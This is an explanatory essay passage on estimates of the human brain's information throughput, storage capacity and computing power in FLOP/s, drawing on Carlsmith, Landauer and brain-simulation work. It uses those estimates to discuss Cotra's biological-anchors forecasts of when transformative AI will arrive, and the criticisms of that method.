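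The ratio depends a lot on where the input is measured. Only about a million fibres lead from the retina to the brain, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that they carry about 10⁷ bits a second, which would make the ratio a million. Caltech, where Meister works, quotes him as saying that the senses take in a "trillion" bits at every moment, a thousand times his paper's figure. Estimates of the output vary less with the method. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also cites a rate of about 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages, four times the typist's rate.

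The main published objection is that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue this in a comment on the paper that the same review describes, and they say that such control occupies most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including activities such as walking could give much higher rates.

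The objection limits how far the number applies to AI. A robot that only had to choose among typed sentences might need to output 10 bits a second, but one that had to keep its balance on rough ground would have to adjust many joints continuously.

### Why a few gigabytes and a petabyte can both be right

Eighty years is about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds. If a person never slept and their behaviour expressed 10 bits a second, it would express 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits in that time, or about 3 gigabytes. That is about 1/300,000 of a petabyte.

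But the 3 gigabytes are the total that passes through a narrow output, and the petabyte is the size of a possible store behind it, which can be much larger. Like the petabyte claim, Zheng and Meister's estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the bits per synapse, using 10¹⁴ synapses and about 5 bits each. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes the result, about 60 terabytes, as an upper bound on capacity, whereas Sejnowski presented the petabyte as a minimum.

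Behavioural tests do not set an upper limit on how fast the brain stores information either. If the brain kept all 10⁹ bits that reached the senses each second, it would fill 59 terabytes in five and a half days. At Landauer's two bits a second, that would take more than seven million years. His tests covered only facts and impressions that people could recognise, so nobody knows which rate is closer for all the brain's synapses together. A synapse in the visual system may owe its strength to years of seeing, and help a person recognise a face, without holding anything a memory test would measure.

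Some of the capacity may also hold copies, since storing each memory across many synapses protects it when a few of them change, and some may hold nothing useful. The two figures would contradict each other only if someone claimed that a person has learned a petabyte of separate facts, or that a brain needs no more than 3 gigabytes to do everything it does.

### Memory in molecules

All these estimates assume that memories are stored in synapses. Charles Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, has long argued that the brain stores them in molecules inside neurons instead, perhaps in RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit. He thinks an animal has to store numbers, such as a distance or a duration, in a form that it can later read and use in calculations. He argues that the strength of a synapse is unsuitable for this because many past events have contributed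 to it and their effects can't be separated.

Molecules would store more information than synapses. Each RNA letter can carry 2 bits, so a strand of 1,000 letters could hold 2,000 bits, about as much as 425 synapses at 4.7 bits each.

The experiment most often cited for the idea is by Johansson and colleagues, who reported in 2014 that single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets could learn a time interval. They repeatedly stimulated a cell's input fibres, then sent a second signal after a fixed delay. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the right moment, although the pattern of incoming spikes contained no information about the delay. Changes in synapse strength alone would not obviously produce such timing. But the result doesn't show that the cell stored the interval in RNA, since slow chemical reactions at the synapse could also produce the delay.

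The matched spines are evidence that synapses play a role in memory. Their sizes agreed closely only when they shared both the same axon and the same dendrite. A record kept centrally in the receiving cell would not by itself explain why each connection has its own size. Long-term potentiation also changes those sizes. This doesn't prove that the sizes hold the memory, because they could result from a record kept elsewhere.

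Molecules also matter in the synaptic account. Bartol and colleagues suggest that CaMKII, an enzyme in the spine, adds up calcium signals over minutes or hours before the spine changes size. The enzyme would help record the memory but not store it permanently. Samavat and colleagues allow that biochemical storage could add to their estimate.

If Gallistel is right, counting synapses could badly underestimate the brain's storage capacity. But an estimate based on counting molecules, like one based on counting tubulins, would need evidence that experience sets the molecules' states and that the cell later reads them.

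### Bits per parameter

Researchers can control exactly what a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, sees in training and then test what it has retained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial collections of facts, each in a form like "USA, capital, Washington D.C." They found that a model can store up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in a form it can use to answer questions. A model with 7 billion parameters could store up to 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

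Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and measured capacity with random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can reduce its errors only by memorising. As they added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity.

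*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The results need not conflict, because one tests whether a model can use a fact to answer a question and the other tests whether it can reproduce a random string. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the amount stored also depends on how long the model trains and how noisy its data are.

The 4.7 bits for a synapse describe the states that an observer could distinguish, while the 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter describe what a trained system has been shown to retain. These figures therefore don't show that a synapse is equivalent to one or two parameters, though people who compare the number of synapses with the size of a model make a similar conversion.

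Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show that a parameter can store much less knowledge than its number of distinguishable states would allow. Their model still stored only 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after they rounded each parameter to one of 256 values. Counting distinguishable states, as Bartol and colleagues did with spines, would give 8 bits. If the same fraction applied to synapses, 4.7 bits would shrink to about 1.2, but there is no reason to expect the same fraction in a system that learns differently.

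Landauer's estimate is the nearest human counterpart to the language-model figure. Spreading his 10⁹ bits over 10¹⁴ synapses gives a hundred-thousandth of a bit per synapse. The comparison is unfair to the brain because the researchers filled their models with data until the models could hold no more, and nobody has done this with a person's memory. Synapses also do work that a test of facts doesn't measure, such as controlling breathing and posture.

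Because Landauer's estimate was so small, Merkle concluded in 1988 that people might build a machine with human abilities using little more hardware than they already had, if they knew how to organise it. At 2 bits per parameter, Landauer's 10⁹ bits fit into a model with 500 million parameters. The largest models that Morris and colleagues trained were three times that size, and language models that large do not have the abilities of an adult. Room for a lifetime's remembered facts is therefore not enough to make a machine as capable as a person. This doesn't refute Merkle, since a better-organised machine might do more with the same storage.

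## How the computing power of a whole brain is estimated

A machine would need enough processing speed as well as enough storage to do what a brain does. NIST's estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second is one of many, nearly all of them short calculations with uncertain inputs. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and examined four ways of doing the calculation. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) summarizes his longer survey and gives the results of each method.

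Carlsmith thought it "more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough" to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and "unlikely (<10%) that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required". Ten V100 chips reach the first figure, and it would take 2,500 supercomputers like Fugaku to reach the second. He thought the brain's "equivalent in FLOP/s" could mean several things, so he didn't offer either number as the single correct one. He also noted that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts disagree.

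### Counting events in the brain

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He considers only signals between cells, since a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing what the cell sends to others. The total is

FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling.

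Standard signalling includes the effect of each spike that reaches a synapse, which costs

number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike.

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arriving spike requires one FLOP, because it adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving cell. He allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike to cover possible complications, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

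The estimate must also include the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for this in each of about 10¹¹ neurons, which again totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper end would be enough to run a model that solves equations for the channels in the cell's membrane but treats the cell as a single compartment. He expects many computational neuroscientists to find that much detail unnecessary.

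Carlsmith gives no separate figure for learning or for signals other than spikes. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, partly because many learning processes are slow. He also doubts that the other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, electric fields, and signals from glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), add much to the total, because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, or their role in tasks is less clear. They could still be essential. A chemical that alters a whole region for a minute might change everything an animal does and still require very little computation.

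The brain's energy use provides some independent support for the firing rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that the energy supply limits cortical neurons to an average of 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100. Recordings may exaggerate the average, because researchers tend to pick up active cells and miss silent ones.

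### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives one spike a second, and each spike requires one FLOP. The total is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the speed of a single V100. Each row of the table changes only one of these assumptions. The alternatives all come from estimates or models that Carlsmith discusses.

| Change | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹⁵ |
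| 0.1 spikes a second | 10¹³ |
| 100 spikes a second | 10¹⁶ |
| 40 FLOP per spike, to model how its effect rises and fades | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 FLOP per spike, to model interactions in dendrites | 10¹⁷ |
| One FLOP per synapse every millisecond, with or without a spike | 10¹⁷ |

Changes to the inputs multiply. With 10¹⁵ synapses, 100 spikes a second and 1,000 FLOP per spike, each of which somebody has defended, the estimate is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a million times the starting figure.

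The last row reflects how some simulation programs work, not a new claim about the brain. These programs update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one spike a second, 999 of every 1,000 updates have no spike to process. Carlsmith's range assumes that a computer can skip the idle synapses. Current hardware often wastes operations on zeros instead, which he regards as an engineering problem.

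Carlsmith finds the arguments that his range is too high more convincing than those that it is too low. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's signals, so a program might not need to model each one.

### From one neuron to 86 billion

Another method is to multiply the computing power needed to imitate one neuron by the number of neurons in the brain. The convolutional network that imitated a layer 5 pyramidal cell used about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so 86 billion such networks would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The much smaller Branch-ELM uses about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, which lowers the total to about 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the first estimate. In 2020, when only the first network was available, Carlsmith listed the 10²¹ figure among the reasons his range might be too low, but the Branch-ELM estimate makes that reason much weaker.

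Even 10¹⁸ is above his range, but dendrites account for little of the excess. Using one ordinary artificial unit per neuron, with the same 1,278 inputs, would bring the total to 2 × 10¹⁷. Most of the computation comes from updating everything each millisecond.

The multiplication also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, though most neurons are very different. According to the blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (Dettmers, 2015), about three-quarters of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Some 50 billion of them are granule cells, tiny neurons with about 15 inputs each. A simple unit with 15 inputs needs about 30,000 FLOP/s at 1,000 updates a second, so all the granule cells together would add only 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Leaving out the whole cerebellum lowers the two totals to about 4 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁷.

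Correcting for the number of synapses could cancel this reduction. According to Dettmers, most neurons in the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, have 5,000 to 15,000 synapses, 4 to 12 times as many as the simulated cell. If the computation needed to run a surrogate rose in proportion, both totals would rise to between one and about three times their original values. The computation for Branch-ELM would probably rise less steeply, since only some of its parameters belong to individual inputs.

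### Scaling up from a part of the brain

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can do:

FLOP/s for the machine × (size of the whole brain ÷ size of the part).

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that first processes an image. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second, and in 1988 scaled that figure up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The scaling factor depends on whether one compares the retina and brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith found factors from 1,000 to 1,000,000, so Moravec's figure for the retina could imply anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

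The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal when something expected doesn't appear, and adapt to different lighting. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

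The two estimates for the same piece of tissue differ by a factor of at least 10,000, partly because they measure different things. Moravec estimated the computation needed to do a useful job, while the other estimate is based on deep networks that copy the cells' responses, as the surrogates of the pyramidal cell do. Carlsmith suspects that the networks use far more computation than the cells' work requires. He is also unsure of the numbers, which depend on image size and how the networks would scale up to a million output cells.

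He tried the method on the visual cortex too. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10⁹ FLOP for one picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and the classifier would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. Scaling this up requires two more numbers: the share of the visual cortex that does comparable work, and how much more computation a classifier would need to match a person. Carlsmith's middle guesses are 1% and a hundredfold. One percent of the visual cortex is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the result is

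10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁶ with the smaller share.

Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the share of the visual cortex that recognises pictures extend the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls both guesses "very made-up", and the share may not be well defined, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. The agreement with the mechanistic method is therefore weak evidence. But an estimate well above 10¹⁷ would require assuming that recognising pictures occupies only a tiny fraction of the visual cortex, and Carlsmith takes this as a slight sign that his range isn't far too low.

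### Energy and communication

The limit method divides the brain's power by the least energy an operation can use. At 20 watts and Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, the brain could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ideal computer with the same power that erased eight bits per FLOP could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If it used the circuit designs of current digital multipliers, which erase many more bits per FLOP, it could perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

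This is not a strict upper limit, because reversible steps avoid Landauer's minimum. Carlsmith still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than these amounts, partly because several experts were confident of this. He also cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy. If that ratio held for the brain's whole energy supply, the brain would process roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second. This is numerically close to the mechanistic range, although that range is measured in FLOPs rather than bits.

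The communication method uses how fast signals move around the brain:

signals a second in the brain × FLOP/s per signal in existing computers.

AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Eight top supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step a second they could make on a standard test. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain's communication with that of a V100 GPU and judged the brain's to be similar or worse, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

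Carlsmith had not checked either calculation. Both assume that evolution balanced computing against communication as engineers do, and neither provides evidence for that. The result also depends on which computers we choose for the comparison, as the gap of at least a hundredfold between the two results shows.

### Older estimates, and a high one

Carlsmith collected many earlier estimates, including several by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. The table sorts some of these estimates by method and adds Dettmers's estimate. The units vary between calculations, operations and FLOP, so small differences between the estimates are not meaningful.

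| Estimate | Method | Main assumption | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | Scaling up the retina | The retina detects edges and motion | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Counting events | 10¹⁴ connections, 200 calculations a second each | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Scaling up a simulated piece of cerebellum | 10⁴ calculations a second per neuron | 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Counting events | 1,000 calculations per event, as an upper bound | 10¹⁹ |
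| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulation | Populations of neurons are enough | 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulation | Spiking neurons are enough | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Emulation | Single molecules matter | 10⁴³ |
| Dettmers (2015) | Counting events | Every synapse interacts with every branch | 10²¹ |

Several estimates based on counting events fall between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Carlsmith points out that they all multiply synapses by firing rates and differ mainly in the values they use, so if the approach is wrong, all the estimates are wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the same brain span 28 powers of ten, depending on the level of detail. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus fell between a model of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸, and a model of the cell's chemistry, at 10²⁵,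 though the attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

Dettmers modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network and called his 10²¹ a lower bound, because it left out proteins, gene activity and learning. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, took the calculation apart:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹.

The first two factors are the number of neurons and 200 time steps a second. The first bracket contains 10,000 synapses and the second contains 250 dendritic branches, each at five recent moments. Multiplying the brackets assumes a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch. Byrnes objects that most synapses are far from any given branch. A program could process each synapse and then each branch, so the two counts should be added. Adding 10,000 synapses and 250 branches gives about 10,000 operations,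 while multiplying them gives 2.5 million.

He also objects to the two factors of five. A program doesn't need to compare every recent moment with every other, because it can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it. That removes a factor of 25. At any given time, most synapses have also been silent for hundreds of milliseconds, which removes about another factor of ten. Altogether he considers the estimate about 50,000 times too high. He asks readers not to divide 10²¹ by 50,000 and treat the result as his estimate, since he was arguing against one number and regards the true computing requirement as an open question. In a note from December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

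The surrogate experiments support Byrnes. Dettmers's total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, and Branch-ELM, which keeps a running state as Byrnes proposes, imitates a pyramidal cell with less than a seven-hundredth of that computation. Even if Branch-ELM's computation were scaled up in proportion to cover 10,000 synapses, Dettmers's figure would be about a hundred times higher. However, Branch-ELM imitates only the cell's electrical behaviour, so the comparison doesn't address Dettmers's point about proteins and genes.

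### The cost of simulating brain tissue

Supercomputer simulations seem to offer a more direct measurement. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the institute's press release (Dueweke, 2025). Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute led the work (Brain/MINDS, *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons*, 2025). The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) adds that the simulation modelled each neuron as a tree of compartments and took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity.

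If the program used all of Fugaku at its full speed of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, each simulated second took 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Real programs rarely reach full speed, so this is a maximum. It is 13,000 times the FLOP per second that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a human brain. The mechanistic method gives only 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the same simulated cortex, based on 26 billion synapses, one spike a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

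Most of the difference comes from the purpose of the simulation. The team wanted to study diseases such as Alzheimer's and epilepsy, including how damage spreads through brain networks. It makes sense to simulate the physical workings of each cell for that purpose, even if a machine could do a mouse's tasks without them. The computing power the simulation used reflects the equations the team chose and the computer it ran them on. In GEN's *Brain simulation*, Arkhipov described the result as "a technical milestone" and said that such simulations are possible with enough computing power.

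The hardware that runs a brain simulation can affect how much computation the simulation needs. Carlsmith describes a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which added computation that a real brain doesn't do.

A 2009 paper by IBM researchers estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In the same year, Dharmendra Modha, one of the researchers, was the source of an estimate that a computer comparable to the brain would need 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, less than 1/25 of the paper's figure. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who also builds large simulations, estimated that a very detailed one would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and later that one including molecules would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

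Even for a fixed set of equations, the amount of computation depends on how accurate the solution must be. Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, studied the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a type of point neuron. They proved that for some inputs, the time needed to compute an answer to n digits grows faster than any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption in computer science.

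Simulating neurons may still be feasible. The proof shows that such inputs exist without identifying any, and Fono and colleagues say the effect may be negligible at low accuracy. A brain probably needs only low accuracy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a neuron's voltage has about 100 distinguishable levels, so the cell could hardly use a tenth decimal place.

### What "enough" means

Carlsmith compares his task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You might calculate that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the job of the steel without knowing whether a better design needs only 10,000. In the same way, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could be enough without being the minimum.

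Dettmers treats his figure as a minimum. But a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the computing needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on what intelligence requires, so it can't establish a minimum.

Dettmers argues that methods that need less computation are unlikely. Brains use so much food that an animal can support only a limited number of neurons, so evolution should have made their processing as efficient as possible. But evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't share, because a brain has to grow from a small genome, fit inside a skull and run on slow, unreliable parts, and evolution could never start again with a new design. The best solution under those constraints may use far more computation than a computer would need. Christiano expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources.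 If he is right, the amount of computation sufficient for those tasks is close to the amount necessary, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

A computer with enough power to match a brain would also need the right software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even if each neuron took as much computation as the convolutional surrogate, simulating them all would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 6% of the speed of one V100. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions, because researchers didn't know enough about what the neurons do.

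Better measurements alone may not solve this. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information.

Engineers can train a system on examples without understanding the brain, but training requires running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, played about five million games against itself. The systems that training can find may also need more FLOP/s to run than the most efficient possible program. Carlsmith treats these as separate questions, and his estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does not cover what training can find.

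His estimate is therefore hard to refute by experiment. If a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s fails at a human task, a better program might still succeed on the same machine. Success on a less powerful machine is more informative, because it shows that less computing power is enough for that task.

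## AI forecasts built on the brain's computing power

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI will match people. Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Kurzweil settled on the late 2020s. Such forecasts depend mainly on when a computer as powerful as the brain becomes affordable.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) also tried to account for training the software. She wrote this draft report at Open Philanthropy, which funded Carlsmith's survey. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford that much. She started from biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology, such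 as the brain's FLOP/s.

### From a brain to a date

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP to do one second's worth of human thinking, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than the brain.

She then estimated how many parameters such a model would have. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she thought a model would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

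The computation needed for training is

FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

In existing networks, the number of examples needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, roughly as its 0.8th power. The seconds per example, which Cotra calls the horizon length, are how long a model must act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to master new skills over several months may have to wait for months. Cotra found anything from a second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. For the short horizon, about 3 × 10¹³ examples reproduce her median:

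10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

A higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s raises the estimate of training computation in two ways, because it implies a larger model, which uses more computation on each example and also needs more examples. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, training would take about 60 times as much computation. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, therefore leads to estimates of training computation that differ by a factor of more than ten million.

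Cotra added three more anchors. The genome anchor keeps the model's speed but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up. The evolution anchor starts from the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra weighted each anchor by her probability that it is the right guide to the minimum computation needed with 2020 algorithms.

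| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None (more than any anchor predicts) | – | 10% |

To get a date, she projected how much computation a company could buy. She assumed that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would also reduce the computation needed, halving it every two years for the medium horizon.

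The medium-horizon requirement would fall from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to about 5 × 10³³ in 2025, still 13 million times what a company could afford. Together the three trends narrow this gap by a factor of about 2.6 a year, so it would close 17 years later, in 2042. Cotra's overall median was later because she put a quarter of her weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, and another tenth on none of the anchors. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

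In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reasons were that she now required less of an AI before calling it transformative, that training with short horizons looked more promising, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast, rather than any new estimate of the brain's computing power.

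### A lifetime of learning

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. Cotra supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. The table shows how many lifetimes of learning each total equals under different estimates of the brain's computing power.

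| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in a lifetime of learning | Lifetimes in GPT-4's training | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Newer models don't always use more computation in training. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), an essay critical of Cotra's method, gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for the earlier GPT-4.5. These figures come from a chatbot's summary of Epoch's work, so they are less reliable than the two in the table.

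If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right for the brain, training GPT-4 and Grok 4 each took far more computation than a person's brain performs while growing up, yet neither model is transformative in Cotra's sense. A lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough to produce transformative AI with the methods OpenAI and xAI used.

Cotra had expected the bare figure to be too low, so she first set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. Her reasons were that AI models already needed much more data than a person, and that babies may start with knowledge built in by evolution, such as what a face looks like. She also cited a brief comparison in which Christiano found that human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

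Cotra also argued that if transformative AI took only slightly more computation than DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, some company would already have paid for it. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She ruled out everything below that level and gave less weight to the range from there to 10²⁷ FLOP, which raised the median to 10²⁸. Grok 4's training used only a twentieth of that, so the adjusted lifetime anchor could still be right.

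Byrnes, who criticized Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power in detail, thinks the best comparison for training an AI is a lifetime of learning. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and what a person learns corresponds to training. Evolution corresponds to the researchers' search for good code, so its computation shouldn't be counted as part of a training run. People do learn a great deal within their lifetimes, including the languages they speak.

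The analogy works as a forecast only if researchers find code that learns as efficiently as a brain. Companies with 20 to 500 times the computation haven't found it. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because his comparison concerns the cost of training once somebody has a good enough learning algorithm. We can't predict from the brain's FLOP/s when somebody will have one.

A lifetime of learning also produces only one person, usually with ordinary abilities. Go schools train many thousands of children to find one world champion, and if all the children's learning counts, the computation needed to produce that skill is thousands of times greater. Whether it should count depends on whether the anchor is meant to measure the computation used to find a champion or only the computation the champion's brain performed.

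### Whether the brain's number constrains the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, rejected her method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount a brain uses hardly constrains how much a computer will need. For example, a brain runs on 20 watts, but that is no reason to predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

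FLOP are more relevant to AI than watts, since more training computation has generally produced better models. But the computation a task takes depends on the method, and the three figures for the pocket calculator differed by a factor of up to five billion. Cotra used a factor of ten to convert from brains to machines, based partly on Christiano's comparisons, in which human inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Those comparisons are weak evidence about thinking, because there is no obvious reason why the ratio should be similar for such different things.

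Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, as engineers discovered how to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920. He complained that people keep making biological forecasts and that these never work. In Alexander's 2022 summary, which presents the dispute as a dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would have pointed to around 2050 even if someone had used it in earlier years. This answers the suspicion that the predicted date moves later as time passes, but it doesn't show that the date is right.

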